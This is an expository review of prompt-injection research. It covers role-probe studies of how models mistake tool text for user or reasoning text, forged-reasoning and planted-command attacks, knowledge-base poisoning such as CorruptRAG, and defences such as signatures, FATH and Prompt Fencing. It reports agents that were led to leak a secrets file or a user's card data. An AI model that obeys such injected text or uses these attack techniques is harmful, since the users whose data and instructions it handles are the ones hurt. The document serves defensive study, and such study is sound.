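A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token from its activations. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe that predicts roles, because the role of a text is correlated with its style. User messages often contain questions, and a model's reasoning has a style of its own. A probe trained on such text could learn to recognise questions, in which case it would not measure the effect of the role tags, the tokens that mark each message's role.

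Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text with no natural role. They took 250 passages from web crawls and similar collections and put each one in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences per model, with the same words under every role. They added filler text so that a token's position couldn't indicate its role, and they left the tags themselves out of the analysis. Any consistent difference between the activations for two copies of a word must then come from the tags around it.

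The probe gives each role *r* a probability based on a token's activations *h*:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*_r · *h* + *b*_r) / Σ exp(*w*_q · *h* + *b*_q), summed over all roles *q*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role and leaves the language model unchanged. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for reasoning "CoTness", after chain of thought, the usual term for a model's written reasoning. They accepted a probe only if it worked on neutral text outside its training data and on real conversations with correct tags.

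The probabilities add up to 1, so the probe always favours some role, even for text that doesn't closely resemble any of them. It also measures only one set of directions in the activations. A high Userness shows that a token's activations resemble those that user tags produce, but not that this resemblance affects what the model does, or that the true tag has left no trace elsewhere.

### Writing style against tags

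Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had written the reasoning and the answers. They ran it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the whole conversation inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for the role it originally had:

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
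|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning kept its CoTness and had a Userness of only 2%. If the tags determined the scores, the last two rows would have fallen to nearly zero in the right-hand column. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so the style of the text must produce much the same effect in the activations.

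A single conversation about tomatoes doesn't prove much, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put the users' messages in tool tags, as in an indirect prompt injection:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | "Toolness" in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
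| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. The results show that style can outweigh the tag in the representation that the tag itself produces. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. That is too strong, since the tags have a small effect along these directions and could have a larger one along others. A probe trained on text with deliberately mismatched tags and styles would show whether the true tag is still recoverable.

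Position can also affect which role a model assigns to text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a "Systemness" of nearly 100%, while a correctly tagged system message inserted at token 100 had only 5%. A long system prompt may therefore lose authority towards its end. Tool results usually come late in the context, so the same effect should make it harder for them to pass as system messages.

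*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared the activations of instructions and user text in Llama 3.1 8B without using role probes. On a standard statistical measure, the difference between them grew from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily through the later layers. This also suggests that models partly separate the two but don't fully maintain the separation.

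### From perceived role to successful attack

Role confusion is a security problem only if it changes what the model does. In their first test of this, Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning, in which an attacker writes text that sounds like the model's own reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time against six OpenAI models available in late 2025, on a benchmark where ordinary attacks almost always failed. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so the attack's success doesn't seem to depend on the quality of the argument.

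When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged text had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting lowered the forged text's average to 29%.

Across 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Much of this trend could come from pooling the original and rewritten forgeries, which differ in both CoTness and success rate. How strong the trend is within each kind is unclear, because the paper reports the original forgeries' success rate on this model as 61% in one place and over 80% in another.

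The second test is closer to an ordinary injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a secrets file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same but surrounded it with text in 212 different wordings and formats. Some stated in plain words that the text came from the user or a tool, others imitated the chat formats of other models, and 30 made no claim about a role. The probe measured the Userness of the command only, not of the text around it.

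The 24% of wordings that claimed to be from the user accounted for all of the top 5% by the probe's Userness score. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

A wording that claims to come from the user might also work for reasons unrelated to Userness, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included the claimed role. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so among wordings that claim the same role, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. Userness therefore helps predict success even after accounting for the claimed role, at least on this model.

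In the bug-fix example, a stranger could post a comment containing a command and, above it, a claim that the command comes from the developer. The comment would still have the tool role, but the claim could make the command's activations look more like those of a user's request. Neither a correct encoder nor a random separator would prevent this.

### Is role confusion the cause?

These experiments change the text and measure the effect on the probe's score and the model's behaviour. They show that style and claimed roles affect behaviour, but the change in the activations could be a side effect. Testing directly whether the activations cause the behaviour requires changing them while keeping the text the same.

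*CounterSteer* (2026) reports such a test using steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. Steering along the user-role direction changed the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b. Steering of the same strength did not change it on Qwen3-30B, but steering along a direction derived from the model's behaviour under attack did. The paper concludes that the role reading is "a model-specific correlate". It also reports a direction that separated attacks cleanly in the activations but had no effect when used for steering, with success rates of 29.9% and 30.3%. Evidently, a probe can be accurate even when the feature it detects doesn't drive the behaviour.

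The same tests suggest that role confusion is a matter of degree, and that an attack can work even if the model only partly mistakes a tool result for a user's message. On gpt-oss-20b, the planted text registered as more like tool text than user text in 96% of samples, but successful attacks still had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports a related experiment on Qwen that copied the role component of the activations from one run into another. A classifier could already read the role at a point in the network where copying this component had little effect on the model's choice of tool. The effect became large only later. The two runs also required different tools, so the copied component may have carried information about more than the role.

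Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that look for injections in a model's activations or attention. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models and compared successful and unsuccessful attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The results below are given as AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

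| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield learns to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. It is better at detecting attacks that fail, probably because an obvious attack is easy both for PIShield to detect and for the model to reject. The role probe and Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, are better at detecting attacks that succeed.

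This fits Ye and colleagues' account, but it is only an association. Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text, not user text, and caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack might explain the pattern. On Gemma 4, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had been rewritten to add a claim of authority, and that claim could have raised the probe's score. On Qwen3.6, only 53 of the 800 had been rewritten, and the role probe's gap was larger.

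Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took the study as confirmation that models cannot separate privileged text from untrusted input, but probes of four models are not enough to establish that. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, wrote that models learn the style of text in each role as well as the tags, which is closer to the evidence.

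### What would show that a model perceives roles

Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections by memorising attacks, but they probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The evidence linking Userness to successful injections comes from gpt-oss-20b alone, and that model may also be unusually easy to probe. In a more informal account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), they note that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but few separated reasoning as clearly as gpt-oss-20b did.

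They also write there that frontier closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't recognise its true role. If so, a model that can't tell real reasoning from forged reasoning would have to rely less on both, and its written reasoning would be a less reliable guide to why it acts as it does. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because they can't use a role probe on a closed model.

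Another possibility, besides perception and memorisation, is that a model has learned to refuse harmful actions whoever asks for them, which would work against many wordings it had never seen. A model that notices an attack may also fail to defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which a probe had flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

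A good test of role perception would start with harmless requests, so that the model has no attack to recognise. The model should carry out a request in the user's message and ignore the same words in a tool result, as SEP tests with its two positions. It should still do so when the request imitates a user's style, claims to come from the user or appears in a position absent from training. Otherwise, the model might be relying on a shortcut, as SecAlign did when it learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. The test should also let attackers change the wording after each failure.

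Researchers can look for matching evidence in the activations of open models. User-style text in a tool result should have high Toolness, and changing only the role component should change whether the model follows the text. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only helps it recognise more attacks. Methods that label every token are good candidates for this test, since *ASIDE* (2025) improved separation scores without any safety training.

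## Signing and verifying external data

Role tokens, separators and training work only if the model follows the labels on its input, whereas ordinary software can check a digital signature. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed that exact data.

### From the publisher to the context

Suppose the maintainer in the bug-fix example wants agents to be able to verify a recommended fix. The maintainer's software first has to settle which bytes to sign. Two files can hold the same data and still differ in a line break or in the order of their fields, and either difference changes the hash. Publisher and reader therefore agree on one way to write the data, called a canonical form. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format for signing the descriptions of an agent's tools, uses a standard canonical form and puts the type of the content and the length of each part in front.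 For an empty description, the bytes are:

DSSEv1 35 application/vnd.assay.tool+json;v=1 2 {}

Here 35 is the length of the type and 2 is the length of the content, which is a pair of brackets. A program that reads the lengths doesn't have to look for a separator, so it can't mistake anything in the content for the end.

Next, the software hashes the content *c* together with its metadata *m*, such as the author, the project, the issue number and the date. It signs the result with the private key *sk*:

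*h* = H(*c*, *m*)

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*)

The hash has to cover the metadata, including the issue number. Otherwise a stranger could copy the signed fix into another issue, where it might do damage, and change the number to match. When the hash covers the number, changing it breaks the signature, and if it is left unchanged, the software can detect that the fix belongs to another issue.

The agent software receives *c*, *m* and *s*, computes the hash again as *h*′, and accepts the text only if

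Verify(*pk*, *h*′, *s*) = true, *pk* ∈ *K*, and *t*₁ ≤ now ≤ *t*₂

where *pk* is the signer's public key, *K* is the list of keys the software trusts for this kind of content, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the signing date and the expiry date. The list is essential. *SPEC Tool Signing v1* has a field for the public key next to the signature, but an attacker can put their own key there with a perfectly valid signature. The signing date is in the same object, which the signed bytes apparently leave out, so software shouldn't rely on that date either.

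The list should also record what each key is for. The maintainer's signature is a good reason to accept a fix for this project, but not a change to the developer's bank details. Someone also has to put the right key on the list. If the agent copies it from the project's web page, anyone who can edit that page can substitute their own.

The software also needs a rule for text that fails the check. It can drop the text, stop the task, ask the user or let the text in as unverified. The last option is weak because an attacker who can alter a document can also delete its signature, and the altered version would then enter as ordinary unsigned text. The software therefore needs a list, made in advance, of the sources that must have a signature. If the software drops text that fails, anyone who can damage a single byte can keep the agent from reading the document.

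*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) adapts code signing, which operating systems use to check programs before running them. The design combines the text, its metadata and a signature in one data object. Before the text enters the context, an enforcement point intercepts the object, checks the signature against a configurable store of public keys, and applies access policies. Tretyakov reports no experiment, and so gives no evidence of how much useful text the check would block.

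### What HTTPS proves

Agents already get some protection from HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic using Transport Layer Security (TLS). When the agent connects to GitHub, the server uses a certificate and a private key to prove that it controls GitHub's address. The two sides then agree on secret session keys and use them to authenticate each block of data. If someone on the network changes a letter of the thread, the check fails and the software closes the connection.

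When an agent loads a page of GitHub comments over HTTPS, TLS proves which server sent the page and that nobody altered it on the way, but not who wrote each comment. GitHub sends a maintainer's comment and a stranger's over the same connection with the same keys, and the agent learns the authors' names only from fields that GitHub filled in.

HTTPS also can't prove to a third party what a site sent. Both sides hold the session keys, so the agent could produce an equally valid record of a page that GitHub never sent. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a record to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited. This matters when an agent gets the thread from a search service, a cache or another agent, because the intermediary can rewrite the text before passing it on, even if every connection uses HTTPS.

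### TLS proofs

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, closes this gap by adding a witness to the session. In its main mode, the reader's computer and the witness each hold part of the session keys and do the cryptography together, a technique called multi-party computation (MPC). The reader can't forge the server's reply without the witness's part, and the witness never sees the page in readable form. In proxy mode, the witness relays the encrypted traffic between the reader and the server.

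The witness has to take part during the session and can't confirm it afterwards. The person who needs convincing can be the witness, and then doesn't have to trust anyone else. When that isn't practical, a notary acts as the witness and signs a statement that it took part in a session with a particular server. The statement includes cryptographic commitments to the data, so the reader can later reveal part of the page and prove that it matches the commitments. Anyone can check the notary's signature, but outsiders can't rule out that the notary and the reader invented the session together. TLSNotary suggests requiring a statement from each of several independent notaries when more is at stake.

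TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply, outside a browser:

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

On slow connections, MPC mode spends most of its time uploading about 30 MB of cryptographic material before the session begins. An agent that fetched forty 2 KB pages one after another over cable would spend almost ten minutes on proofs, and most web pages are much larger. Proxy mode is fast enough for many tasks, but it requires more trust in the network, and some sites may block the witness because its address belongs to a data centre.

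TLSNotary is still in development and has released a first beta. PSE, the research group that develops the protocol, schedules version 1.0 for the second half of 2026 in its *TLSNotary* roadmap and lists support for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, as paused. Peer, a payment service that was a prominent user of TLS proofs, has moved its checks to secure hardware. Peer says this cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one, but its users now have to trust the hardware's maker.

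A TLS proof of the GitHub thread would show that GitHub sent these comments under these names. It would authenticate the stranger's comment just as well as the maintainer's, and a reader who wants to know who wrote the fix would still have to trust GitHub's records.

### Content credentials

Content Credentials attach the signature to the content, so it can stay with a file as it moves from site to site. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and is best known for photos and video. According to C2PA (2025), a credential holds statements about a file's history, such as how its maker edited it and which earlier files went into it. The credential must also contain a hash that ties it to the file. The maker signs the credential with a key whose certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

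A valid C2PA credential is well formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by someone with a certificate from a recognised authority. C2PA is clear that this doesn't make the credential's statements true. An agent's developer may need to trust a much shorter list of signers, because an authority that confirms a publisher's identity doesn't vouch for the publisher's advice.

Support for text is recent. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the standard, which covers plain text documents. It also reported more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but this figure doesn't measure how much web text has a credential. Version 2.4 defines three ways to attach a credential to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can include or link to the credential in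 its header, source code can include it in a comment, and plain text can end with it as a string of invisible characters.

Defences that delete hidden text would also delete a credential stored in invisible characters, so the agent software has to extract and check the credential before it cleans the text.

C2PA notes that platforms also routinely remove or corrupt credentials, for example when they resize a picture, so a missing credential is weak evidence of tampering. A site can use a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to look for the lost credential. But fingerprints usually match near duplicates too, and a near duplicate of the maintainer's fix might differ by one dangerous command. C2PA recommends that a person review such matches, which doesn't help much when an agent is working alone.

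### Signed tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's server sends the agent software a name, a description and a list of parameters, and the software adds them to the context. In tool poisoning, an attacker who controls a tool's description hides instructions for the model in it. In a rug pull, the server sends a harmless description until the user has approved the tool, then replaces it with a malicious one. SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* points out that MCP has no built-in way to detect the change.

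Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed an extension to MCP with signed, versioned tool definitions. Any change requires a new signed version, and the user has to approve the tool again. Comparing the new definition with the approved one catches a rug pull, and a saved hash would be enough for that. A signature check alone would miss it, because the tool's author holds the right key and can sign the harmful version too. The signature lets the software distinguish an update by the author from a replacement by someone else.

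*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and proposes signing every message between the agent and the tool, with a nonce and a timestamp. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so publication doesn't make it a standard. The current version, revised in August 2026, expires in February 2027.

Tool descriptions are better suited to signing than web pages because they are short, they have an identifiable publisher, and the agent reads them whole. However, the signature on a description doesn't cover the program behind it, so a remote tool can start returning different results at any time while its description stays the same.

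### Checking a single passage

Many agents never read a whole document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into passages, converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the context. With an ordinary signature, the publisher signs the hash of the whole document. The hash of one passage won't match it, so the software would need the rest of the document to check the signature.

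The publisher could sign every passage separately. A Merkle tree achieves the same with a single signature. Suppose the manual has four passages, *p*₁ to *p*₄. The publisher hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root *r*, remains:

*a*ᵢ = H(0, *p*ᵢ) for each passage

*b*₁ = H(1, *a*₁, *a*₂) and *b*₂ = H(1, *a*₃, *a*₄)

*r* = H(1, *b*₁, *b*₂)

*s* = Sign(*sk*, (*r*, *m*))

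The 0 marks a passage and the 1 marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as a passage. Building the tree takes seven hashes.

Now suppose the software has retrieved only *p*₃. Along with the signature and the metadata, it needs two hashes from the publisher, *a*₄ and *b*₁:

| Step | The software computes | From |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*₃ | The passage *p*₃ |
| 2 | *b*₂ | *a*₃ and the supplied *a*₄ |
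| 3 | *r* | The supplied *b*₁ and *b*₂ |
| 4 | Whether *s* is a valid signature | *r* and the metadata |

Verifying one passage therefore takes two supplied hashes, three computed ones and a signature check. If someone has changed a letter in *p*₃, *a*₃ changes, and so do *b*₂ and *r*. An attacker can't restore the original *r* by supplying a different *a*₄ or *b*₁, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

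With four passages, the proof saves only one hash over a signed list of all the hashes, which would need three supplied ones. Each doubling of the number of passages adds one hash to the proof. For 1,024 passages, the software needs 10 supplied hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each, while a plain list would require 1,023 hashes, or about 33 KB.

Merkle proofs work only if the agent retrieves the same passages that the publisher hashed. Retrieval systems split documents into passages of different lengths, often with overlaps, and some store a model's summary, which a Merkle proof can't cover. It is simpler for a company that runs its own collection to check each document's signature once, when it adds the document, and then protect the collection against changes. Merkle proofs are more useful when somebody else runs the collection.

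A valid proof also doesn't cover what the software left out. If *p*₂ warns against a command and *p*₃ gives the command, *p*₃ still passes the check when the software omits *p*₂.

### The four kinds of tampering

GitHub comments don't have signatures from their authors. If they did, the result would depend on who signed. The maintainer might sign individual comments, with the agent software admitting only those, or GitHub might sign the whole thread as a host:

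| Kind of tampering | Only comments signed by the maintainer enter | GitHub signs the whole thread |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a comment after signing | The check fails | The check fails |
| Instruction injection by a stranger | The comment stays out | The check passes |
| Agent data injection by a stranger | The comment stays out | The check passes |
| A false statement | The check passes if the maintainer signed it | The check passes |

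A host's signature covers whatever the host publishes, including posts by strangers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, showed how attackers can exploit a trusted site. They tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a web browser, with a fake refrigerator shop that asked for credit card details. The agent gave away the user's private data in all 10 trials when a Reddit post directed it to the shop, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly.

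Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted Reddit. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of that trust, because the Reddit post also contained instructions that the direct test lacked. The agent is also now old. Still, a signature from Reddit would have been valid in all ten cases, and software that treated that signature as a reason to trust the post would have made the attack easier.

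Signatures by individual authors fit the developer's request much better, since she asked for the maintainer's fix and nobody else's. They don't protect her if the maintainer turns hostile or someone steals the maintainer's private key. The strict rule of admitting only the maintainer's signed comments also keeps out helpful comments by other people. If the software also admits unsigned comments, a stranger can type a false verification mark, which the model may mistake for a real one.

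### Poisoned knowledge bases

In knowledge-base poisoning, an attacker adds a document to the collection that a RAG system searches. The document states something false but gives the model no instructions. If it gets past the checks, it can affect many later queries and sessions, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. The survey also lists attacks that use poisoned documentation and examples to steer models toward bad code.

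The best-known early attack is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. A planted text has to rank high enough for the software to retrieve it and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The simplest way to make it rank high is to paste the expected question at the start. Korn (2026) reports in *Architecture Matters* that PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question in systems that retrieved five, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The model may therefore have read only the attacker's texts.

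The attack can work with fewer than five planted passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 cases in which PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer. In 91 of them, at least one planted passage also produced that answer on its own. This result does not show how well a single planted passage works when genuine passages contradict it.

Korn tested this with 921 questions and about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, using GPT-5-mini throughout. He planted one document per question, in two versions. One was an ordinary passage with a false answer. The other followed CorruptRAG, a 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which opens with the question and claims that sources with the correct answer are out of date. The attack success rates below cover only questions that a system answered correctly before the attack and for which it retrieved the planted document:

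| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of the ordinary false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval: the model reads the top 10 passages | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic: the model can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate: one model instance per passage | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive: the model writes code to sift about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

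An agent that looks for more evidence is much harder to fool, though CorruptRAG still succeeded against it in more than 40% of cases. The recursive system did best, but it also read far more genuine text than the others. Korn acknowledges that the extra text may explain this result just as well as better reasoning would.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also planted one document per question. Each document reads like a news story that gives the accepted answer, invents events that made it obsolete, and names several institutions that supposedly support the new one. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases against four small models. However, two of the three question sets came with collections of 200 or fewer genuine passages, so the planted document had little competition. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the third set, which had 9,139 passages.

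A larger collection does seem to weaken some attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But in Korn's tests, the software retrieved the CorruptRAG document from among millions of passages almost every time. It retrieved the ordinary false passage, which didn't contain the question, only about 61.5% of the time in the systems that searched for ten passages at once. A large collection therefore offers some protection against an ordinary false passage, but very little against one written to be retrieved.

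None of these attackers alters an existing document, so signatures on the genuine ones don't stop them. Requiring a trusted signature on every document would stop them, as long as they can't get one. This could keep an outsider's upload out of a company's policy collection, but it would do little for Wikipedia, where the site's signature would also cover a vandal's edit.

Korn uses the ordinary false passage partly to represent honest errors, such as an outdated policy that someone forgot to remove. Such a document may well have a valid signature from the right department. When plain retrieval returned the passage, the system accepted the false answer about half the time.

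Signatures could also expose ToxicRAG's false endorsements, because the institutions it names have not signed the text. But the agent software would have to report the real signer to the model, and the model would have to give that information more weight than a convincing story. Lu and colleagues leave tests of defences, including provenance checks, to future work.

### Replay and stolen keys

A signature remains valid even after the signed content becomes outdated. Suppose the maintainer signs a comment recommending version 4 in March, then finds a security hole in that version and signs a correction in June. An attacker who controls a cache can mount a replay attack by continuing to serve the March comment with its valid signature. A TLS proof has the same problem, since a notary's statement from March remains good evidence of what the page contained in March.

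In a live exchange, a nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. The agent sends a fresh random value, and the tool has to include it in the signed reply, so an old reply won't match. A publisher who signs a document once for thousands of readers can't include a fresh value from each of them. The document can instead have an expiry date or a version number, and the software can refuse any version older than the newest it has seen. A short expiry limits how long an old document remains useful to an attacker, but the publisher has to keep re-signing the document. If the publisher stops, agents will reject the document even if its advice is still correct.

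When someone steals a private key, the owner has to revoke it, and agent software has to check for the revocation. The thief can put any signing date on a file, so C2PA uses a time stamp from an independent authority to prove that the signed file existed at a certain moment. If the theft happened in June, software can keep accepting files with a time stamp from May and reject later ones.

C2PA also recommends that signers include evidence that their certificate was valid when they signed. This evidence can't reveal a key theft that the owner discovers later, so the software still needs a current list of revoked keys and a rule for when it can't reach that list. If it accepts the text anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a stolen key. If it refuses, the same attacker can stop the agent from reading any signed text.

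Revocation is even harder for text that the agent has already read. Text that passed the check in January may be in a search index or a memory file by June, and removing it requires a record of where it was stored.

### How little of the web is signed

A web agent that accepted only signed text would have almost nothing to read. Most articles, forum posts and emails have no signature that agent software could check against a list of trusted authors, and the C2PA provenance standard has only recently begun to support plain text. If the developer admits unsigned pages as well, the agent will read the text from strangers that the signatures were meant to keep out.

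Keyfactor recommends signing what an organisation writes for its own agents, including system prompts, standing instructions and approvals. Although it sells signing products, it puts tool results and retrieved content outside the scope of signing, and advises that an input that is awkward to sign probably belongs under other controls. This advice is realistic for the open web, but it goes a little too far, because signatures work well for closed collections with few authors, such as a company's policies, a regulator's rules or a catalogue of approved tools.

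## Signing prompts and the agent's own record

An organisation can sign the text that its own software writes, such as a system prompt, a user's request or the saved history of a session, but it can't make the rest of the web sign its pages. The program that checks these signatures needs only a few keys, all belonging to the organisation.

A program can check such a signature by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the signed one, then stop if they differ, but a language model can't do this reliably. When a prompt tells a model to trust the text inside a certain tag, the model relies on the tag's appearance and the surrounding text, both of which an attacker can influence.

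*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacking agent that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to make models leak secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This check was presumably easy, since a program can search a reply for a known secret. It is much harder for a program to determine whether a command in a GitHub comment is the fix the developer asked for.

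### Secret words and secret tags

In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) proposed replacing sensitive verbs in the user's request with secret words. In his experiment, an encoder, which was a copy of GPT-4, changed "delete", or any phrase with that meaning, to "toeowx". A second model translated "toeowx" into a real deletion command and "delete" into an invalid one. Text from an email never went through the encoder, so a planted request to delete something should have produced only the invalid command.

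Suo tested this on GPT-4, which he instructed through its prompt, and on ChatGLM-6B, a small open model that he fine-tuned. No attack succeeded on either model. GPT-4 carried out every encoded user command correctly, while ChatGLM-6B carried out between 73% and 100% correctly, depending on how the user phrased the request.

Despite its name, Signed-Prompt doesn't use cryptographic signatures. The secret word works like a password that the software includes in every request to the model. Because the model has to interpret the word, an attacker could try to make it reveal the word or write the real command directly. Suo's test attacks tried neither and only asked for a deletion in various ways and languages. The word also authenticates the action but not its target. If the user asks the agent to delete the files listed in a note, anyone who can edit the note can choose which files are deleted.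 No one seems to have tested the method independently since.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also relies on secrets that the model handles, but adds a program that filters the model's output. For each request, the software generates five unpredictable tags. Two mark the user's instruction and the external text in the input, and the other three mark the model's reasoning, authorised response and unauthorised response. The prompt instructs the model to put its answer to the user in the authorised tag and anything else, such as an answer to a planted question, in the unauthorised one. A simple parser then passes on only the text in the authorised tag.

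In the adaptive attack on FATH, the planted text contains false tags and tells the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorised section. Wang and colleagues tried three attacker goals, and also tested FATH on GPT-3.5 with one component missing:

| Attack success rate, adaptive attack | Repeat a link | Answer another question | Do another classification task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 60% | 98% | 72% |
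| Llama 3 8B, FATH | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, no defence | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH without the secret tags | 6% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH without the sorting instructions | 34% | 38% | 56% |

Both components help, but the instructions for sorting the answers matter more than the secrecy of the tags. The defence also made the answers somewhat worse. When GPT-3.5 scored them out of ten, the average fell from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3.

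FATH uses a message authentication code only to generate tags that an attacker can't guess, never to check who wrote a text. The right tag therefore shows only that the model classified the answer as a response to the user. If planted text causes the model to misclassify the attacker's answer, the parser passes that answer on. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, attacked FATH again and cite the result as evidence that a model's classification remains probabilistic even when combined with cryptography.

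### Prompt Fencing

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses real signatures. His software splits a prompt into segments and puts each one in a "fence", a pair of XML-style tags with these fields:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type | Instructions, content or data |
| Rating | Trusted, partially trusted or untrusted |
| Source (optional) | For example, the system prompt or a user's upload |
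| Timestamp (optional) | When the software made the fence |
| Signature | Computed from the segment and all the other fields |

The signature works like a publisher's, except that the application signs every segment, including text from strangers. The application's signature on a GitHub comment would certify only that it had rated the comment untrusted.

Before the model receives the prompt, a gateway extracts each fence and checks its signature. If any fence fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. It can also remove the signatures, which the model doesn't need. The model then has to respect the ratings. No current model has been trained on these fences, so Peh used a list of rules in front of the prompt to instruct the model to follow instructions only from trusted fences and to ignore any instructions, system notes or commands in untrusted ones.

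He tested the system on a task in which a model rates restaurants from reviews. Half the reviews ended with a false end-of-review marker and a "system note" with an instruction to give a rating of 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 119 of 150 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 141 of 150 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 260 of 300 in all. With fences, none of the 300 attempts succeeded.

The signatures can't have caused this drop by blocking attacks. The application had put each hostile review in a fence, rated it as untrusted and signed it, so every attack passed the gateway's signature check. The protection must have come from the tags and the rules, though the visible signatures may also have affected the models. The rules mention system notes, which is how the attack was disguised.

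Peh compared the fences only with a raw prompt that had neither tags nor rules, so his results don't show whether the signatures themselves had any effect. Testing that would have required a control with the same tags and rules but no signatures. He also did not test indirect injection through retrieved documents, and his models had no tools to misuse. He calls the result a proof of concept and warns that current models may still follow instructions in untrusted text.

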